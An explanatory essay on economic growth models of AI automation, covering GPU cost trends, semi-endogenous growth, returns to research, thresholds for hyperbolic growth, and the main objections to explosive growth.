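Hanson's two-year halving has held up well for the arithmetic that AI uses most. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia released for data centers between 2007 and 2025. Performance per dollar rose by 40.8 percent a year for 16-bit arithmetic, doubling every two years, and by 31.3 percent a year for more precise 32-bit arithmetic. In Hanson's model these rates give growth of 0.45 and 0.36 per year. The prices are not adjusted for inflation, so computing became cheaper relative to other goods slightly faster than these rates imply.

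Progress since 2023 has been faster but uneven. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. Nearly all the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Three years that include one such change are a weak basis for a long-run trend, and Epoch AI's range is 36 to 66 percent a year. At the central estimate of 49 percent, Hanson's model gives growth of 0.51 per year.

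Both studies use manufacturers' published peak speeds, but real workloads often run more slowly because chips wait for data from memory. Memory has also become cheaper much more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity per dollar rose by only 9 percent a year and access speed by 7.8 percent. If the cost of machine workers fell in line with the cost of memory capacity instead of arithmetic, growth in Hanson's model would be about 0.14 per year. The true figure probably lies between this and the arithmetic-based estimate, since AI needs both.

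A memory shortage pushed up server prices in 2026. *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc 2026) reported that the increase would apply to Nvidia's biggest customers from early 2027. In November, *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira 2026) described increases that manufacturers imposed months after customers had signed contracts. At the recent pace of improvement, a 15 percent price increase cancels about four months of progress and a 45 percent increase about eleven. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported signs of oversupply at around the same time. Hanson's growth rate depends on the trend over decades, so price swings of this size have little effect on it unless memory remains scarce.

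## Machines that also do the research: when growth becomes hyperbolic

In Hanson's model, general technological progress is fixed at 1 percent a year however large the economy becomes. But progress comes from research, and machines that can do every job can also do research. As the economy grows, it can fund more research, so progress and growth can speed each other up. Whether this makes growth hyperbolic depends mainly on how much harder research becomes as technology advances.

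### One design, any number of factories

A robot arm can work in only one factory at a time, but every factory can use the same design for the arm. Economists call ideas nonrival because one firm's use of an idea doesn't limit anyone else's. Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this property in 1990.

An economy can double its output by doubling its machines, buildings and materials while using the same designs. If technology also doubles, output in an AK economy quadruples. Production therefore has constant returns to physical inputs alone, but increasing returns to physical inputs and ideas together.

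Once machines do all the work, the economy can reinvest its output in both the physical inputs and the research that produces ideas.

### When people do the research

Charles Jones proposed a simple equation for research in 1995:

change in A per year = θ × A^ϕ × R^λ

A is technology and R is the amount of research, such as the number of researchers. θ is a constant here and no longer stands for impatience. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles yearly progress. If it is lower, progress less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent ϕ measures how existing technology affects research. It is positive if past discoveries help researchers make new ones, and negative if new discoveries are harder to make because the easier ones are already gone.

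Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ / A^(1−ϕ)

If ϕ is below 1, the denominator rises as technology improves, so a fixed number of researchers achieves slower and slower growth. For A to grow at a constant rate, the numerator must grow as fast as the denominator. That happens when

growth rate of A = r × growth rate of R, with r = λ/(1 − ϕ)

The returns to research, r, are the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Erdil and Besiroglu take an r of about 0.32 for the US economy from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and co-authors studied how research productivity has changed over time. At that value, doubling all the research ever done improves technology by 25 percent.

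With λ at 1, an r of 0.32 corresponds to a ϕ of about −2.1. Once technology has doubled, doubling it again in the same number of years takes 8.6 times as many researchers. If the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 1.3 percent a year. If the number of researchers stops growing when technology is improving by 1 percent a year, that rate halves within 32 years, and technology improves by only 58 percent over a century.

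Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth. Research produces technology, but long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, which in turn depends on population growth. With an r of 0.32 and an exponent on capital of 0.3, total output eventually grows about 1.5 times as fast as the population. Erdil and Besiroglu see this as one reason long-run growth has never gone far above 3 percent a year, roughly the fastest that human populations grow. They say the theory also explains why world growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century, when population growth slowed in richer countries. They acknowledge rival explanations, in which institutions such as property rights matter more than the number of people.

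### When output pays for the research

Now let machines do the research, and suppose that the economy spends a constant fraction of its output on them, so that R is proportional to Y. The production function for goods is

Y = A × K^β

where β is the exponent on reproducible capital. It is 1 in an AK economy and 1 − γ if land receives a constant share γ of income.

Suppose output doubles and stays there. Capital eventually doubles too, which multiplies output by 2^β. Research spending also doubles, which eventually multiplies technology, and therefore output, by 2^r. Together, the two effects multiply output by 2^(r+β).

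If r + β is greater than 1, each doubling is more than enough to produce the next, so the growth rate rises with the size of the economy and growth is hyperbolic. If r + β equals 1, each doubling is just enough to produce one more, and growth can continue at a constant rate. If r + β is less than 1, the growth rate falls toward zero, although output keeps rising.

With β equal to 1 − γ, the condition for hyperbolic growth becomes

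r > γ

Growth becomes hyperbolic only if the returns to research, r, exceed land's share of income. An r of 0.32 would exceed it by a wide margin, since Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu express the same condition in terms of β, the returns to scale for labor and capital together, which must exceed 0.68. They consider this easy to meet because existing estimates of β are well above that level.

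This also partly answers the "knife edge" objection that the exponent must be exactly 1. When machines also do research, any β between 0.68 and 1 makes growth accelerate. The knife edge moves to β = 0.68, where growth is exactly exponential, and there is no particular reason for a real economy to have that value.

But the condition assumes a constant land share. If land is hard to replace, its share rises as capital accumulates, and the acceleration ends once that share reaches r. Research could postpone this by finding ways to use less land, a kind of progress that general improvements in A don't capture.

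### How fast research gets harder

Estimates of ϕ aren't always directly comparable, because papers define it differently. In their main argument, Erdil and Besiroglu write ϕ for what Jones would write as 1 − ϕ, so their ϕ of 3.1 would describe the same research process as Jones's ϕ of −2.1. All values here use Jones's definition.

An appendix to the same paper instead uses two meta-analyses by Pedro Neves and Tiago Sequeira, which suggest a ϕ of 0.8 and a λ of 0.2, making r equal to 1. (With those values, the long-run formula implies that output grows 2.4 times as fast as population, not 1.5 times as the appendix reports.) The two published estimates of r differ by a factor of three, but both are well above any plausible present share of land.

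The figure of 0.32 also averages over very different fields. AI software and chips have both improved far faster than the economy as a whole. Ho and co-authors estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012. Such fields can have much higher returns to research than 0.32, but they make up a small part of the economy.

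*Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* challenges the semi-endogenous reading. Bloom and co-authors found that research effort had to keep growing to sustain progress even on individual products. The post argues that this finding is inconclusive because firms could abandon a product when it becomes too hard to improve and start a new one. If the number of products rises with population, research effort per product can stay constant while overall growth continues.

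The implication for automated research depends on how the number of products would grow in a machine economy. If the number still grew only with the human population, machine researchers would raise research effort per product without limit, and growth would accelerate more easily than r = 0.32 implies. If it grew along with the number of machines, effort per product would not rise, so the growth rate would not rise either.

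### The date of infinite output

To find a date, take Ord's growth equation, with the exponent now called c:

dY/dt = k × Y^c

where dY/dt is the rate of change of output and k is a constant. The growth rate is then k × Y^(c−1). If c is above 1, the solution is

Y = Y₀ / [1 − (c − 1) × g₀ × t]^(1/(c−1))

where Y₀ and g₀ are the starting output and growth rate. The bracket reaches zero, and output becomes infinite, after

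1/((c − 1) × current growth rate) years

In an AK economy with research and no depreciation, capital grows at rate sA. On a path where the growth rates of technology and capital stay in a fixed ratio, technology and output must also grow at rates proportional to A.

The research equation makes technology's growth rate proportional to A^(ϕ−1) × Y^λ. Setting this proportional to A gives Y^λ proportional to A^(2−ϕ), so A is proportional to Y^(λ/(2−ϕ)). Output's growth rate is proportional to A, and hence

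c = 1 + λ/(2 − ϕ)

If λ is 1 and ϕ is −2.1, c is 1.24. An economy on this path that is growing at a rate of 0.30 per year reaches infinite output after 4.1/0.30, or about 14 years. Each time technology doubles, capital grows 8.6-fold and output 17-fold.

| Years from now | Growth rate per year | Technology | Capital | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6.8 | 0.60 | 2 | 8.6 | 17 |
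| 10.3 | 1.20 | 4 | 74 | 294 |
| 12.0 | 2.40 | 8 | 630 | 5,000 |
| 13.7 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Technology is only eight times better at year 12, but the economy has 630 times its original capital. If energy use grew in proportion to capital, waste heat would be warming the Earth by about 6 degrees. The equation would have stopped describing a real economy well before the last row, so the date is a measure of how quickly growth accelerates while the equation holds, not a forecast.

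Erdil and Besiroglu reach a more general exponent by another route. Output's growth is the sum of a contribution from technology and one from capital, and a sum of positive numbers is at least as large as any weighted geometric mean of them. They choose the weights so that A cancels out. What remains is a lower bound in which the growth rate rises in proportion to output raised to the power

(r + β − 1)/(β + 1/(1 − ϕ))

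This power is positive exactly when r + β exceeds 1. When β = 1, it equals λ/(2 − ϕ), as above. The table uses this power to show how land and the returns to research affect the date, assuming λ = 1 and current growth of 0.30 per year.

| Land's constant share | r = 0.1 | r = 0.32 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 years | 14 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 70 years | 16 years | 6.8 years |
| 10% | never: constant growth | 18 years | 7.0 years |
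| 20% | never: growth slows | 31 years | 7.5 years |

The date when growth becomes infinite also depends on λ, even when r is fixed. If researchers duplicate much of each other's work, so that λ is 0.2, but r is still 0.32, an AK economy growing at 0.30 per year reaches that date in 27 years instead of 14.

Finally, the formula assumes that research is already contributing its full share. At a growth rate of 0.30, technology contributes 0.07, several times faster than it improves now. Suppose instead that full automation arrives when technology is improving by 1 percent a year, with a saving rate of 0.2, depreciation of 0.05 and no land. If A starts at 1.5, output becomes infinite in the equations after about 19 years. If A starts at one third, which means machines are more expensive, this takes nearly 90 years, even though the condition for hyperbolic growth holds comfortably.

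### Hyperbolic growth without full automation

Aghion and colleagues consider cases where machines take over only some of the work. In one, machines do all the research and people produce all the goods. Output then pays for machines that improve technology, but more machines don't directly produce more goods, so β is zero. The condition for hyperbolic growth becomes r > 1 or, with λ at 1, a positive ϕ. An r of 0.32 is far below that threshold.

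Letting ordinary capital help people produce goods isn't enough either. With an exponent of 0.35 on capital, r + β is 0.67. If population grows by 1 percent a year, fully automating research raises the long-run growth of total output only from 1.5 to 2.0 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one by itself. Automating production matters more because it raises β, which makes up most of r + β.

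Another example from Aghion and colleagues automates part of the research and part of the production. Output is a Cobb-Douglas combination of tasks, as in Zeira's model, so β equals the share of production tasks that machines do. Let m be the share of research tasks that they do. Growth is hyperbolic if

m × r + β > 1

Neither share needs to reach 100 percent for growth to become hyperbolic. If r is 0.32, machines must do 68 percent of production tasks when research is fully automated, and 84 percent when it is half automated. If r is 1, any two shares that add up to more than 100 percent are enough.

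The published proof of this result had a mistake in its last step, though the result was correct. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) reports that Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. Jones had long used the problem to test AI models, and in December 2025 ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced a shorter proof that he calls elegant.

The Cobb-Douglas assumption matters much more than the mistake did, because it lets abundant machine work make up for scarce human work without limit. If research tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1, the tasks that still need people eventually limit how fast research advances. Automating another batch of tasks then raises the level of technology once but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged.

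Continuing automation can still raise that rate. If σ is 0.5 and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining research tasks each year, the effective number of researchers grows by 2 percent a year while the actual number stays constant, by the same arithmetic as in goods production. At an r of 0.32, this adds about 0.6 percentage points to the annual growth rate of technology, but growth stays exponential.

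### Two feedback loops and a threshold of 13 percent

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single technology A with a network of sectors. Researchers improve AI software, chips and the technology for making ordinary goods, and progress in one sector helps research in the others.

Automation creates two feedback loops in this economy. In the technological loop, which runs directly between research sectors, better software and chips provide more and better AI researchers, who improve software and chips further. In the economic loop, a more productive economy can buy more chips, which run more AI workers, who raise output again. Growth becomes hyperbolic if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to research.

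*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary by the same economists, says the test needs only three inputs: today's labor share, how quickly returns to research diminish in each technology sector, and the fraction of tasks that machines do in each. They take the returns to research from Bloom and co-authors and from Ho and co-authors. If machines take over the same fraction of tasks everywhere, automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate, and growth becomes hyperbolic at a threshold of 13 percent.

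The simpler economy with a single technology has a much higher threshold. Suppose capital starts with an exponent of 0.35 and r is 0.32. If machines take over a fraction f of all tasks that people do in production and research, growth is hyperbolic when

0.35 + 0.65f + 0.32f > 1

which requires f to exceed 67 percent. The threshold falls to 13 percent when computing has technologies of its own, with much better returns to research than the economy-wide average. Davidson and colleagues find that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring hyperbolic growth closer as automating a task in the production of final goods. The low threshold is therefore largely a finding about chips, and it depends on whether hardware research keeps its historically high returns.

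In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. This case is far above the threshold because one sector is fully automated. Davidson and colleagues point out that reaching infinite output can take many decades close to the threshold. The 13 percent figure comes from a different experiment, so the six-year timeline does not apply to an economy that has just passed 13 percent.

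Both figures come from a model with Cobb-Douglas tasks, in which the work that still needs people creates no bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks matter. With σ below 1, a growing stock of AI workers makes each further AI worker less valuable, and growth trails off, as in Jones and Tonetti's work on weak links. Sufficiently fast automation can offset this by continually giving the machines new tasks. In an economy with bottlenecks, a one-time rise to 13 percent would therefore not be enough, and the share would have to keep rising quickly.

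That makes 13 percent a weak guide to what will happen when AI reaches it. AI did perhaps 1 percent of US work by itself in mid-2026, according to the Anthropic Institute, which measures work differently than the paper does. The paper's more lasting contribution is to identify what to measure, especially the returns to research in software and chips, because those sectors have the strongest feedback loops.

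### When people were the reproducible input

Before the nineteenth century, the number of human workers rose with output, because higher output mostly fed more people instead of making each person richer. A larger population had more ideas, which raised output again. The machine economy would have the same loop, but building a robot would take much less time than raising a child.

Michael Kremer developed this argument in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his simplest model, each person raises the level of technology by the same percentage each year, whatever that level is, and population adjusts to the food supply. The growth rate of population is then proportional to its size, which gives hyperbolic growth with a c of 2. Kremer found roughly this pattern in estimates of world population from prehistory until the mid-twentieth century.

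He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the largest region, Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The theory predicts this order, and the comparison relies less on exact population figures. But it covers only a few regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

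The loop broke when people who became richer stopped having more children, a change known as the demographic transition. Erdil and Besiroglu date the break to around 1900. In a 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson argues that machines able to replace workers could restore the loop. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he gave explosive growth this century a tentative probability of 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

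The historical data behind this argument are hard to check. Economists reconstruct population and output before about 1800 from scattered evidence, and small errors in early growth rates change the shape of the curve. David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output going back thousands of years. Ben Garfinkel questioned whether the early data are reliable and whether they show a gradual acceleration. Growth may instead have jumped a few times, such as with the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and stayed fairly steady in between.

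Growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but a single jump could have many causes, including new institutions or cheap coal. The case for feedback between population and ideas is stronger if the growth rate also rose gradually over the preceding millennia, but the data are worst for that period.

The historical argument is also in tension with the modern estimate of r. Land was scarce in an agrarian economy, and the condition r > γ applied to people as it would to machines. If land received a third of income, an r of 0.32 would have been slightly too low for hyperbolic growth. Either returns to research were higher in the past, perhaps because many easy discoveries remained, or the acceleration had another cause. The first explanation is quite plausible, but it implies that r can fall over time, which weakens the case for extrapolating today's value far into the future.

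The forecast for machines follows from nonrival ideas, reproducible workers and an r above land's share. Economists can study each of these with modern data, so the forecast doesn't depend on settling this dispute. History would add evidence that such a loop can operate for a long time.

### If ideas run out

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why research gets harder. One is the burden of knowledge, meaning that a scientist has to learn more and more before reaching the frontier of a field. The other is fishing out, meaning that researchers find the easy ideas first. An AI system might ease the burden of knowledge by absorbing far more of what is already known than any person can, but better researchers do not increase the supply of ideas left to find.

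The estimate of 0.32 for r already includes fishing out at its past speed, so the objection holds only if research becomes much harder than this estimate implies. At 0.32, each doubling of technology requires 8.6 times as much research as the previous one to take the same time. With land receiving 5 percent of income, growth stays hyperbolic until r falls to 0.05, where each doubling requires about a million times as much research as the last.

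Technology could also have a maximum. Hyperbolic growth would end there, but machines could still build more machines. If land isn't yet scarce, the economy becomes an AK economy with the highest possible A and grows at sA − δ. Growth would therefore still be very fast if technology had improved a lot before progress stopped, but slow if machines were still expensive.

Erdil and Besiroglu think it very unlikely (by which they mean a probability of 1 to 10 percent) that research proving harder than expected would prevent growth of 30 percent a year. They argue that sufficiently cheap artificial workers could produce such growth even if technology did not improve. This argument depends on an accurate estimate of what those workers would cost.

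### If experiments take time

Some research can't go faster no matter how many machines work on it. A crop trial needs a growing season, and a test of whether a material lasts ten years takes about ten years unless engineers can speed up its aging. Trammell and Korinek therefore make the effect of automated research depend on how well the work can be done in parallel.

A low λ represents the problem only partly. It lowers the value of extra researchers, but the equations still reach infinity even with a λ of 0.2. A minimum time for experiments rules infinity out. Suppose that ϕ is below 1 and every result arrives at least a month after the spending that paid for it. This month's results then depend on past spending, which was finite, so technology and output are finite at the end of the month. The same reasoning applies to every later month.

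When experiments take time, growth can still accelerate without bound, but output stays finite at every date. The delay hardly matters until output doubles in about the time an experiment takes. At a growth rate of 0.30, output doubles every 2.3 years, so a delay of several years would slow growth far more than a delay of a month, which would have little effect. Simulation can replace some experiments, though researchers need real measurements to know when to trust a simulation.

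### If some processes cannot improve

Aghion and colleagues compare computers with power plants. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War. Power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and Carnot's theorem limits how much work any engine can get from heat. If both are essential to production, the slow improvement in power plants eventually limits how much progress in computing can raise output.

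This limit has a different effect once machines can do every task. Suppose σ between tasks is 0.5, half of all tasks become infinitely productive, and the other half never improve. The economy then moves nearly all its capital to the tasks that never improve, and output per unit of capital, A, rises fourfold and then stops rising. If A starts at one third, it ends at 1.33. With a saving rate of 0.2 and depreciation of 0.05, growth rises from 0.017 to 0.22 per year and stays there until land or another fixed input becomes scarce.

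So tasks that can't improve cap the growth rate, while tasks that only people can do cap the level of output. Machines can always add capacity to a process that has stopped improving, for example by building a second power plant as efficient as the first, but they can't add people. The objection is strong against infinite output and extremely high growth rates, but much weaker against growth several times faster than today's.

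The same reasoning applies to an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system improves its own abilities faster and faster. In Aghion and colleagues' version, the productivity of cognitive tasks becomes infinite but physical tasks remain essential, so the direct effect on output may be modest. A large effect requires the AI system to discover ways to make physical work more productive, and that research may need experiments, equipment and materials.

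### If innovation stops paying

Companies do much of the world's research for profit, and faster research can reduce that profit. Aghion and colleagues describe a model in which each innovation displaces the one before it and requires two steps, one that machines can do and one that needs people. As machines make the first step faster, new products become obsolete sooner, and the return on paying people to do the second step falls. In the limit, firms stop paying for it and growth tapers off.

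Easy copying could have a similar effect. If AI systems can quickly figure out how a rival's product works, inventors may prefer secrecy to patents, because a patent publishes the design. Ideas would still be nonrival, but fewer firms could use each one, and research would add less to the economy's productivity.

The argument is weaker when machines do both steps, because the cost of an innovation can then fall along with the time it stays profitable. Governments could also pay for research directly, as they already do for much of basic science. The derivation of r + β > 1 assumes that the economy spends a constant share of output on research. If profits fall, somebody would have to choose to maintain that share.
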